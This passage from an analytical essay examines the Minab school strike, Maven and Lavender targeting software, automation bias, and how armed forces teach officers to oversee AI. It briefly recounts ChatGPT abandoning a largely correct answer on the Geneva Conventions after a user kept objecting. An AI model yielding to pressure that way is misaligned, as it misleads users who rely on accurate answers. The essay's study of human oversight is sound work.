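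American databases continued to list the site as military. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the main target database, in which each entry is assigned to an organisation responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that responsibility for this entry probably lay with either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East. Even this person could not say which, and that lack of clarity may partly explain why the listing was not corrected.

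One analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. But the digital intelligence tool the analyst used had no link to the official target database. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

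People then approved the strike. A three-star commander usually approves such targets after legal advisers review them, but it is not public who approved this one. It is also unclear whether anyone requested the optional vetting by the wider intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

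Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

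### Whether people or AI made the mistake

In March, Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blamed people for the strike. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site on a list that people had compiled. Analysts missed the changes in the images or failed to put them in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

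This is a good reply to the claim that a machine picked the school. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven suggested and ranked targets for the campaign and issued their coordinates, but none said that it had first proposed the school. A former senior defense official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. Albergotti's article is weaker on why nobody caught the error later. It appeared less than three weeks after the strike, and it describes how final reviews are commonly done, not what reviewers did with this target.

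Bloomberg published a fuller account in September, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. Erfan (2026) summarises it at length in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. Its headline is misleading, because the investigators reportedly listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the entry for Minab. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

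The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Albergotti explains how a false entry got into the database and stayed there, a failure that had nothing to do with AI. The officials in Bloomberg's account explain why people trusted the entry in 2026. If staff skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, they made an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that most of the military experiments could not detect.

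Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts are harder to reconcile. In one, staff waited for a warning that never came, and in the other, commanders received warnings and ignored them. Both could be true, because an alert that thousands of entries need checking is different from an alert that a particular building now looks like a school, and the people who saw the first may not have been the people waiting for the second. The published accounts also do not establish that the platform with the alerts was Maven.

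The Asser Institute's legal commentary *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* takes a third position, arguing that targeting platforms of this type can flag the age of data and prompt further checks, so using old data, if confirmed, was a preventable failure to configure the system properly. On that view, Palantir's reply would not settle much, because the people who set up the software for Central Command could have set it to prompt for a newer image.

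### Missing staff and an unpublished investigation

Central Command had also lost most of its staff responsible for reducing civilian harm. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce such harm and assigned about 200 personnel to it. ProPublica reports that around 90 per cent of that effort was gone by the start of the war, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, though the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. These teams mapped where civilians lived and worked and checked the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other forbidden targets. According to Erfan's summary, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

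Former members of the teams say their work would have made a difference, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. Some critics of the programme thought the law of war and existing procedures already protected civilians well enough. Even ten people could not have studied thousands of targets closely, but they could have quickly compared the target list with public maps of schools, which would probably have been enough in this case.

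The office that oversees responsible use of AI across the Pentagon was also short of staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, as reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Its staff do not review individual targets, so the shortage probably had no direct effect on the strike.

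By 11 March, a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible for the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported. A general from outside Central Command then led a full investigation and submitted findings in April. In May, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings by late September, and they appear to have remained unpublished in early December. The United States has officially conceded only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the nearby base.

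The delay affects training as well as accountability. CNN's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" investigators' interview findings and let only a handful of officers see them, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. The DIA had also not begun the detailed review of imagery and intelligence that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Officers can't learn from an inquiry they aren't allowed to read, and Patriot crews had already suffered because they similarly weren't told about a known fault.

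Erfan reports that the United Nations considers the strike likely to meet the legal definition of a war crime. An honest mistake about a building does not usually meet that definition, so a great deal may depend on whether commanders knew how old their intelligence was. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This opinion is close to the argument about nominal control, but it concerns such systems in general and adds no new facts about Minab.

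Central Command has changed its software and its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, again summarising Bloomberg, lists dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more public information about civilian activity and must follow stricter rules for refreshing old targets before a strike.

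These repairs look sensible and suggest that the earlier gap was fixable. But Maven still can't correct the official database, so somebody has to act on what it flags. The repairs may also strengthen the habit that officials described to Bloomberg. Staff wrongly assumed that Maven checked the age of intelligence, and now that it does, they will be right to assume so except when it misses something.

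### Who could have caught the error

Several people between 2016 and the strike could have prevented it, and they did not all lack the same thing.

| Who | What the task required | What reportedly happened | Would education have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Reading the images | Saw the changes; the note never reached the target database | Little; the skill was there |
| Staff maintaining the entry | Comparing the old label with new images | Reviewed the site without updating it | Partly |
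| Central Command's Maven users | Knowing what the software did not check | Some expected it to flag old data | Probably a good deal |
| Commanders | Delaying or dropping doubtful targets | Bypassed warnings | Uncertain |
| Civilian-harm team | Enough people to review targets | Most posts gone | No |

The argument for education is strongest for the people who used Maven at Central Command. They needed to know that an entry appearing in Maven did not mean anybody had recently confirmed it. A general course on machine learning might not have mentioned this, since the problem lay in a database, not a model. An hour on where Maven's information came from, followed by an exercise with an expired entry hidden in the list, would have been more useful. The staff would also have needed time to act on what they knew. According to Erfan's summary, the software condensed hours of building and vetting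 target lists into minutes, and even a well-taught analyst with a few minutes would have to choose which targets to check.

It is harder to say what the commanders lacked. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders had the authority to stop the strikes and had been warned that the intelligence was old. They would then resemble Wood's negligent shooter more than the commander who has never heard of the harvest problem. The strike would be an example of human control used badly, which even extensive technical teaching might not have prevented.

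More charitably, officers may have stopped treating warnings about old data as a reason to wait because they had seen them for years. According to The Decoder's summary, US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Suppose that only one old entry in a thousand described a building that civilians had since taken over. A commander who approved a thousand such targets should expect, on average, to hit one such building, and the chance of hitting at least one would be about 63 per cent. An officer who has worked through that calculation may find it harder to regard the warning as routine. But it will not change the mind of an officer who has accepted the risk for the sake of speed, and only a superior or a binding rule could then change the decision.

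Officer education would not, however, have connected the 2019 note to the target database, finished the replacement database on time, or refilled posts that the defense secretary had cut. Staff officers also did not decide how quickly the campaign should begin. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether striking more targets wins the war. That question is for generals and politicians to answer, and limiting tempo is a different remedy from training.

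Much of the missing expertise predates AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. His account supports the claim that armed forces neglect the skills oversight requires, but it changes which skills they should teach. An officer who knew how to maintain a target file would have been more likely to catch the error at Minab than one trained to distrust an AI system's output.

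Software might also have caught the error. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target automatically with services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. Albergotti adds that reviewers who noticed something odd could already have requested a computer comparison of old and new images, though nobody seems to know whether they did. Someone who understood what such tools could do might have run that comparison on every old entry in the target list, so ignorance of AI can lead people to use it too little as well as to trust it too much.

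### Lavender and Maven in Somalia

At Minab the software seems to have passed on an old human mistake, whereas reports about Lavender, an Israeli system, describe errors that came from the software itself. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although a sample had shown that about one identification in ten was wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

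If the officers' account is accurate, 20 seconds is how long the review took, unlike the 86 seconds for Iran, which is a calculated figure. Confirming that a target is male would miss most of the errors, however well the reviewer understood the software. The fault would lie mainly with whoever decided that such a check was enough. The officers' account is hard to reconcile with the Israeli experiment in which personnel were warier of a machine's targets than of a human officer's, although a wartime workload could explain the difference.

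Neither case shows whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous overall. In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars study published with The Intercept in November, Shabibi (2026) examined US operations in Somalia, where Maven's computer vision came into use in December 2017. Civilian harm then increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The study counts against claims that AI had already made strikes safer, but it can't show that Maven caused the increase. The US government still classifies which strikes used Maven, so nobody outside it can compare them with strikes that did not. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased civilian harm on its own.

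Shabibi also describes one attack in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, the software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify who was inside. If Barakat's account is true, the commander drew a conclusion that the detection could not support.

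## What officers are taught about AI

A one-hour lesson on where Maven's information came from might have helped the staff who prepared the Minab strike. It is hard to tell from official announcements whether armed forces give such lessons, because officials use "AI training" to mean at least three different activities.

An officer who asks a chatbot to summarise a book on Napoleon is learning history *with* AI. An officer who studies why an image classifier fails in snow is learning *about* AI. If an instructor gives an officer a list of forty targets, one based on an expired record, and asks which to send back, the officer is learning to *oversee* AI in the use of force. The premise that armed forces teach too few of the people who need teaching concerns this third kind of learning. The other two may help, since an officer whom a chatbot has misled about Napoleon may read a target file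 more carefully, but they don't replace practice at rejecting targets.

### Nine subjects and no list of students

In December 2019 the US Congress ordered the defense secretary to draw up a strategy for teaching AI to service members in "relevant occupation fields". The law listed nine subjects, including software coding, how neural networks reach decisions, military applications, ethics, and the biases and weaknesses of AI. The nine subjects cover the technology and its effects but not the behavior of its users, such as their tendency to accept wrong output. The secretary could add other subjects.

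The law also left the Pentagon to decide who should study them. Williams (2020), an Air Force major on a fellowship at the White House science office, complained in *A DOD Education Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that the department had no specific plans to put AI into officers' schooling. He described a "say-do" gap between what senior leaders said about AI and what his own military education had covered. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy had promised the department's workforce access to training but didn't require anyone to take it.

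Williams reproduces a model of the AI workforce that a national commission had developed with two Pentagon bodies. Under this model, a battalion commander should have a basic understanding of how AI reaches decisions and of "the sources of failures and errors". For an end user, such as an intelligence analyst or a pilot, the model lists only the ability to use systems and apps. This nearly reverses the actual need for detailed knowledge, since analysts are the first to see the output. The commission later recommended that most end users also learn about AI's limitations.

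In September 2020 the Pentagon published an AI education strategy that sorted its workforce into people who lead, drive, create, embed, facilitate or employ AI. Three years later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. It had defined a set of AI jobs but had not made anyone responsible for marking them in personnel records or developing a qualification programme, and it had set no timetable for this work.

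The department replied in August 2024 that it would finish marking the jobs by September 2026 and the wider definition by March 2027, though it needed more money for the marking. By September 2025 it had given the GAO no further information, and the GAO still listed two of its three recommendations as open and the third as partly addressed. In October 2026 another GAO report with the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. Its summary does not specify which ones, so it is only indirect evidence that the problem has persisted.

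Even a complete list of the AI workforce would miss many of the people who matter for human control. The GAO was asking about people whose jobs require AI skills, such as computer scientists. A targeting officer who reads a list from Maven, or a general who approves it, might not count.

### Forty-five minutes for every Marine

The US Marine Corps has set the broadest requirement. On 7 May 2026 its headquarters ordered every active-duty and reserve Marine, officer and enlisted, to complete a basic AI course by 31 December. *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), a blog post about the order, describes an online module of about 45 minutes that explains key concepts, presents practical uses through interviews with Marine experts, and introduces GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots. A Marine spokesman said the course emphasises "AI awareness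 and practical application rather than technical expertise".

The Corps enters completion in each Marine's training record, so in January it should know almost exactly how many Marines have finished the course, but that number doesn't measure what they can now do. The blog post warns that a Marine who finishes confident but with little sense of how AI fails may be more dangerous than one who stays sceptical. It offers no evidence from Marines, but Horowitz and Kahn's survey gives some reason for concern, because people with a little knowledge of AI were more inclined to follow its advice than people with none.

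Training 170,000 Marines for 45 minutes each takes 127,500 hours, enough to give more than 3,000 officers a full working week of training. The comparison is imperfect, because an online module needs no classroom and a week of realistic exercises needs many instructors, but it shows that the Corps chose to train everyone briefly. That makes sense if any Marine may use a chatbot for paperwork, but overseeing targeting software requires many more hours of training for far fewer people.

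The Corps also plans intermediate and advanced courses for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Its AI plan distinguishes ordinary users and technical builders from leaders, who must understand AI's risks and usefulness well enough to make operational decisions. An advanced course for those leaders would be the natural place to teach oversight.

Access to AI has spread faster than instruction. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its three million personnel in December 2025, and more than a million people had used it within about two months. The Marines made it their official chatbot in early 2026, months before the order to take a course. People mostly use the platform to draft, analyse and plan supplies, and few of them can approve a strike, so this gap is less alarming for the use of force than it looks. It still shows that the department readily hands out a tool before deciding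 what users should know.

The Pentagon's department-wide standards for AI training were unfinished at the end of 2026. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported on 7 December that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was working on "very basic" requirements. Intelligence analysts need such training more than most because they check what the software flags. Cybersecurity staff may be further ahead. In November, a senior official detailed plans to make AI a basic part of their training, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI in its 2027 budget, the Congressional Research Service notes.

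Armed forces are also creating specialists. The blog post on the Marine order reports that the US Army established a job category for AI officers, 49B, in December 2025 and planned to transfer the first volunteers into it by the end of September 2026. In April the Department of the Air Force approved a plan that combines basic AI literacy for everyone with a career path on which specialists can be promoted without becoming managers. That path could help technical officers, who have long had to give up their speciality to gain authority. Commanders could consult these specialists about a program's faults if the services post them to targeting staffs as well as to software teams.

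### A wargame at the Army staff college

In November 2025, 32 students from two staff groups at the US Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, spent a day on a wargame in which an AI agent worked out how the enemy would react to their plans. Five students and instructors had built the agent in little more than a week, at no cost. Students and faculty had two hours of basic instruction in using AI, writing prompts and overriding the output, according to *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), an article from the college's public affairs office.

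The students played nine turns in the day, compared with about two in an ordinary game with dice. In each turn, which took around 20 minutes, they entered details of their plan, received about a page and a half of results, discussed them and sent back clarifications. Hauck writes that the agent uncovered blind spots in the plans and encouraged more creative thinking.

The students mostly used AI to learn how to run a joint operation, rather than learning about AI itself. The main published measure of success was the number of turns. The article doesn't report how often the agent was wrong or how many of its mistakes the students caught. A group with a page and a half to read and debate every 20 minutes could easily miss some. Instructors could test this next time by altering one of the nine results and seeing which group objects.

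The students seem to have drawn a sensible lesson. Captain Regina Ebell, who had used AI only casually before helping to build the agent, called it "not a magic box that you turn loose and trust blindly". But Ebell had spent days testing prompts and watching the outputs change, while most of the 32 had two hours of instruction and a finished tool. If building the agent taught the most about its weaknesses, the five builders probably learned more about oversight than the players did.

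The college's School of Advanced Military Studies, which educates planners, ran an experimental AI module lasting several days in the 2025 academic year. Students also developed that module, and a course that depends on volunteers may disappear when they graduate. West Point already teaches cadets about AI, according to Kahn and colleagues, so younger officers arrive with some preparation, but the majors at Leavenworth left their academies too early to benefit.

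### Lacey and Woessner on AI in the classroom

Teachers at American war colleges disagree about how freely students should use AI. James Lacey of Marine Corps University removed all restrictions on its use in the classes he controlled during the 2024–25 academic year, and describes the results in *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom* (2025). One student had AI analyse Lacey's published writing and predict the questions in an oral exam, and all four questions Lacey asked were among the predictions. A team produced a 6,000-word essay on the Philadelphia campaign of 1777 almost entirely with AI.

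Lacey concluded that essays no longer showed what a student knew and stopped using them for assessment. He planned to split seminars of 15 or 16 students in half so that nobody could hide what they didn't know, and to ask for the prompts behind any written project to follow the student's reasoning. He dismissed the fear that AI would replace critical thinking, because students can use it to challenge assumptions and collect opposing views.

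Matthew Woessner, a dean at the National Defense University, agrees that banning AI would be futile. But *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom* (Woessner, 2025) proposes a "middle way" in which officers must show several times a year, through oral exams, handwritten exams or class discussion, that they can read, write and reason without AI. Woessner would also teach students that AI makes mistakes and that its programmers' choices shape its answers, for example by giving several AI systems the same moral dilemma and comparing their replies.

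His main evidence is what he saw while teaching at the Army War College. Students who readily questioned their classmates showed "a strange type of deference" to AI on controversial subjects. Even when the AI gave no definite answer, the way it framed a debate was enough to steer them.

One of Woessner's own conversations with ChatGPT shows that scepticism about AI does not make up for gaps in legal knowledge, though he draws a different lesson from it. In a discussion of the atomic bombing of Japan, ChatGPT answered that a country must obey the Geneva Convention even if its enemy ignores it. Woessner objected until ChatGPT changed its answer to say that the enemy's violations could change those obligations. Yet the first answer was close to the standard legal view. States that join the Geneva Conventions promise to respect them "in all circumstances", and the articles Woessner cites against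 this deal with states outside the convention. He also omits that the convention protecting civilians dates from 1949, four years after the bombings. Woessner is an experienced scholar and was already sceptical of ChatGPT, but he needed a better knowledge of the law to recognise that its first answer was mostly sound.

Lacey replied in November in *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He argued that it makes little sense to teach war college students to live without AI, because they are about 40 or older and have worked without it for almost their whole careers. He thought they probably all knew that AI makes things up. His new students had received about four hours of instruction on the leading chatbots and a study tool. They told him they used AI to summarise readings, challenge their own conclusions and build agents that commented on negotiations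 in the style of Bismarck or Churchill. Several said AI had improved their thinking.

Lacey now wants AI to teach the basics for two hours a day, leaving the rest of the day for wargames, case studies and research. He cites an American private school with a similar timetable and a Harvard study in which physics students learned faster from AI tutors than in class. Those results concern mathematics and physics, where a tutor can check the answer. They also don't show whether students would notice when the tutor was wrong.

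His argument about age is a good one for now, though it addresses only the worry that people who start with AI never acquire a skill, not the worry that people lose skills they already have through disuse. Officers typically reach staff college after about 13 years of service and war college after about 20. The argument will therefore stop applying when those commissioned since chatbots became common arrive at staff colleges in the mid-2030s and at war colleges in the early 2040s.

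Neither Lacey nor Woessner has measured what they disagree about. Lacey relies on what students told a professor who was known to favour AI, and Woessner relies on his memory of class discussions. They disagree less about assessment than their rhetoric suggests, because both trust face-to-face questioning. But AI can help students with that too, as it did for the one who predicted all four of Lacey's questions. A college could learn more by randomly choosing some seminars to have AI-free checkpoints, then later testing all students both with and without AI.

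Their dispute is mostly about learning with AI. Woessner's lessons on AI's fallibility are more relevant to oversight, but finding the flaws in a chatbot's essay on Hiroshima doesn't give an officer practice in stopping a strike that a superior wants.

### What a curriculum review can show

A careful review of courses could settle some of these questions. In *Breadth or Depth*, Wadle and Venable (2025) conducted such a review to address an older dispute over whether war colleges still teach war. They traced the Air War College's courses back to about 1952, when half the programme covered international relations and global strategy and the other half covered air warfare. They also compared the current programmes of several schools and found, for example, that war takes up roughly five-eighths of what students must study at Air Command and Staff College. They concluded that most of what senior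 officers study is military history, theory and planning.

Wadle and Venable both teach or do research at military colleges, so they had a stake in the answer. The long history also comes from a single school, partly because some others "are wary of sharing curriculum information". They accept that the effect of schooling is hard to measure, and argue that nobody can establish a causal link between officers' schooling and the American failure in Afghanistan. The same caution applies to blaming the Minab strike on the staff colleges.

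Their article mentions AI only in passing, as one more technology for schools to absorb. Reviewers doing a similar study of AI teaching would find it harder to decide what to count. They could class the Leavenworth wargame as planning, AI or both. They would find rapid progress if they counted every class in which students opened a chatbot, but the total might be very small if they counted only classes in which students had to catch a wrong output. They would therefore need to see the exercises and exam papers as well as the course titles.

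Joint Chiefs guidance from 2020 and 2022 requires schools to assess how well graduates were prepared for their next posts, which gives the schools a reason to collect better evidence. A staff college could, for example, ask the headquarters that receive its graduates whether those officers can find the weak entries in a target list.

### The 2026 overhaul of the war colleges

While teachers debated AI, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, began changing officer education for other reasons. On 6 February 2026, *Rebuilding the Warrior Ethos in Professional Military Education* (2026), a memo from the Department of War (the Trump administration's second name for the Department of Defense), ended the Pentagon's graduate-level military education, fellowships and certificates at Harvard for active-duty personnel, starting with the 2026–27 academic year. Hegseth wrote that Harvard discouraged open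 debate, was biased against military action and had "troubling partnerships with foreign adversaries". The memo also ordered a review of graduate programmes at other Ivy League universities, and at any others with similar faults, to see whether public universities and the military's own master's degrees offered better value.

A second memo, the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), followed on 27 February. It calls for senior leaders who can think critically, "free of bias and influence". According to *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell*, it also ended selected fellowships and certificate programmes from the same academic year.

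The effect on technical degrees is uncertain. Officers usually take such fellowships in place of a year at a war college, so ending them need not affect a captain studying for a master's degree in computer science. But the review covered all graduate programmes for active-duty personnel at the universities concerned. The Harvard memo gives no figure for the places lost, technical or otherwise. If the review also closed AI programmes, the armed forces would have fewer programmes for officers who later teach AI, including those the Army sends to graduate school before they teach at West Point.

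Hegseth then turned to the military's own colleges. The Department of War's *Task Force to Ensure Senior Service Colleges Focus on Building Warfighters* announced a 90-day review of their standards, staff and curricula to ensure that they produce warfighters "rather than social justice warriors". The memo behind it, the Department of War's *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Our Senior Service Colleges* (2026), calls for officers who are "critical and reflective thinkers" and can plan joint operations. The announcement does not mention AI.

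*Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the outcome came on 9 November, in a memo with 33 directives. *Hegseth Orders Sweeping Overhaul of Military Education to Refocus on Combat Lethality* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises the official release, attributes the changes to the task force's review. *Pete Hegseth Orders Military Education Overhaul as Impeachment Looms* (Parry, 2026) gives the fullest list. War and staff colleges must introduce standard wargames or comprehensive exams at the end of their courses. Colonels and lieutenant colonels with recent operational commands will teach as new "Warfighter Chairs". Newly hired civilian teachers will work on renewable three-year contracts without tenure, and the Pentagon wants most full-time teachers at the senior colleges to have military or defence experience.

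Parry reports that under this plan, students should receive more instruction in AI, as well as in joint warfare, military history and defence strategy, from the 2027–28 academic year. The colleges have until early February 2027 to report their first changes and until early May to develop the new assessments.

Hegseth argues that the colleges had drifted towards theory and ideology and away from preparing officers to win. In *The military needs strategic thinkers, not just operators*, Pollock (2026) objects that the reforms mistake the purpose of military education, which is to teach officers how to deter conflict and turn military power into lasting political advantage. Wadle and Venable had warned a year earlier that narrowing the curriculum could have "dire consequences". They also doubted Hegseth's diagnosis, since by their count the colleges already spent most of their time on war.

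Much of the oversight of AI depends on what the new wargames include. A standard test for senior officers would come closer to a measured threshold than anything in the rules on human judgment. The Pentagon could compare colleges and track results from year to year if the test's designers include a flawed machine recommendation and score who catches it. But if the game mainly rewards speed and the number of targets destroyed, students will learn to approve whatever the software recommends.

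The staffing changes could also either improve or weaken what officers learn about AI. An officer who used Maven during the Iran campaign could teach colleagues where its data came from, if the Pentagon lets instructors discuss the Minab investigation. Three-year contracts would also let a college replace teachers whose knowledge of AI had gone out of date. But most people who understand how AI fails work at universities and companies, and some may turn down such a short contract at a college that prefers teachers with military backgrounds.

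### Britain and China

The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence lets those in charge of each AI system define competence in using it. Instruction on oversight is therefore likely to be part of courses on particular equipment, which are harder for outsiders to find, so looking for a single national course would probably understate what the country teaches.

The Chinese military has been unusually open about its officers' weaknesses. Since the mid-2010s its newspapers have complained of "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The complaint is older than the current generation of AI and concerns command in general. But a commander who can't judge a situation unaided may welcome software that offers an assessment, and has little to check it against. The slogan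 is also used to push units to train harder, so it isn't a measure of how common the problem is.

China's military now puts AI at the center of its plans. Civilian companies and universities have become its main suppliers of the technology, according to the blog post on the Marine order. Chinese officers may therefore depend on outside engineers much as American officers depend on Palantir.

### Documented, missing and unpublished

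| Teaching | Audience | Length | Kind of learning | Published measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine basic course | Every Marine | About 45 minutes | About AI, with some use of it | Completion |
| Army staff college wargame | 32 students | Two hours of instruction, then one day | Mostly with AI; some on overriding it | Turns played |
| Lacey's classes on AI tools | Marine Corps War College students | About four hours | With AI | Students' own accounts |
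| Reformed war and staff colleges | Majors to colonels | From 2027–28 | AI as a subject | Standard wargame or exam, still to come |

The documented courses are short, recent or small, though some are imaginative, and most teach officers to use AI well. In *AI in Military Education*, a November 2026 article on the role of military schools, Augier and Porchia hope for "warrior-scholars comfortable with AI across domains and regardless of careers". Comfort with AI is a reasonable aim for a force that has to adopt new tools, but it could be a drawback in officers who check target lists unless they also get practice at finding errors.

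The latest public evidence shows some clear gaps. The Pentagon had not finished defining its AI workforce when the GAO last checked in September 2025, and its intelligence training board was still working on basic requirements in December 2026. By February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the understaffed oversight office Oliverio described.

Armed forces have not shown publicly that they teach oversight to enough people, but this doesn't prove that they fail to do so. Other instruction may exist without being public, and units that use Maven could be running excellent classified exercises with planted errors. However, some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence, so whatever training they had received did not make clear what the software left unchecked.

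Auditors with security clearances could replace this guesswork without publishing anything secret. They could list the Maven users at one headquarters and the commanders who approve targets there, then check how many had ever taken a test in which an expired record was hidden in the file.

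## Training compared with design, staffing and prohibition

If auditors found that few Maven users had ever faced an expired record in a test, an armed force could train them, but another remedy might be better. It could restrict what its systems do, redesign the screens, hire specialists, slow the campaign, license the people who approve strikes, or ban some weapons outright. Most of these alternatives still depend on someone knowing how the system fails, though that person is often not the officer who approves the strike.

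### Limits set before activation

The economist Herbert Simon used the term *bounded rationality* to describe how people reason sensibly within a simplified picture of a world too complex for them. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* applies this idea to weapons. People have *mission autonomy*, which means they decide what a weapon should do and within what constraints. The weapon has *platform autonomy*, the freedom to select and engage targets within those constraints. The Harpy, for example, circles over an area and dives into any radar that fits criteria people set beforehand.

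The argument for relying on such limits is that people can't be expected to judge well in the final seconds before a strike. Schraagen calls human error "a symptom of a system that needs to be redesigned" and would rather constrain the weapon than retrain its operator. He cites the engineer Mary Cummings, who goes further. For targets that move or appear suddenly, she wants the weapon certified, meaning that rigorous tests must prove it performs better than people would in similar circumstances.

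*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, turns the idea into a planning checklist. Staff would set flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time a weapon may operate without human contact. The Pentagon could also forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. Such limits would make the weapons less useful. Deveraux accepts that allowing attacks only on air-defence systems and tracked vehicles would answer the most pressing international concerns, but thinks it would restrict commanders too much.

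Because of these limits, expertise shifts to designers, testers and planners. Schraagen describes a commander who asks whether a system from an allied country has been thoroughly tested, and hears from the experts that it has. The commander still doesn't know whether the tests resembled this battlefield. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes a real case in which Maven's image-recognition models, trained on Middle Eastern imagery, were of little use in Ukraine until developers added pictures taken there. ARI wants every system to come with a "model card" that lists gaps in its training data, its known failures and the uses it isn't certified for. Such a card might have helped the Patriot crews if someone in the battery had read it.

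The people who set the limits can also trust the machine too much. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that automation bias can distort the earlier decision about how much of the targeting to hand over.

Limits work less well for decision-support systems, because people may use their outputs for purposes the designers never considered. Automatic checks may help more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes one that searches the area around a target for sites on the global no-strike list. The user chooses the radius, the other data to search and the number of checks. Palantir sees potential in adding phone locations and recent photographs, because the no-strike list can be out of date. A user who chose too small a radius, or searched only an outdated list, would get a reassuring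 but unreliable result.

### Screens that make people check

Experience alone does not protect people from bad advice. In an experiment that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises, radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Experienced radiologists did better than novices but still made more mistakes when the readings were wrong. This is a reason to change the design of the interface as well as train the people who use it.

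The usual method is a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that interrupts automatic acceptance. For example, an analyst might have to record what a building is before the software shows its own label. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such features reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. Explanations can make people accept more wrong recommendations. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. So a screen that shows the newest image and the record's date beside each target would probably help more than a written explanation.

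But the results are not consistent. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing features failed to reduce bias. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many prompts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the features that work best also tend to annoy people most, and too much interruption lowers performance. Crews may switch the features off, as sailors did with the touch screens on the John S. McCain.

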